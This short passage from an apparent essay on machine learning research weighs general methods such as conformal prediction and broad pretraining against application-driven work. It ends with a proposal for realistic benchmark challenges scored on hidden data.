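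There is also a strong case for general methods, and Rolnick and colleagues accept that both general and application-driven research contribute. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction work with almost any classifier, and few hospitals could pay for a method of their own. Broad pretraining is among the most general methods and has one of the best records on shifted data. Each approach also contributes to the other. For example, researchers designed Fourier neural operators to solve equations of fluid flow, and these operators now help to predict the properties of materials.

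Corso and colleagues suggest combining the two by setting realistic challenges where the model is one part of a larger system and teams work out how reliable each part has to be. Such a challenge could give every team the same 1,000 local records, let them divide the labels as they liked, and score the resulting decisions on a much larger hidden set.
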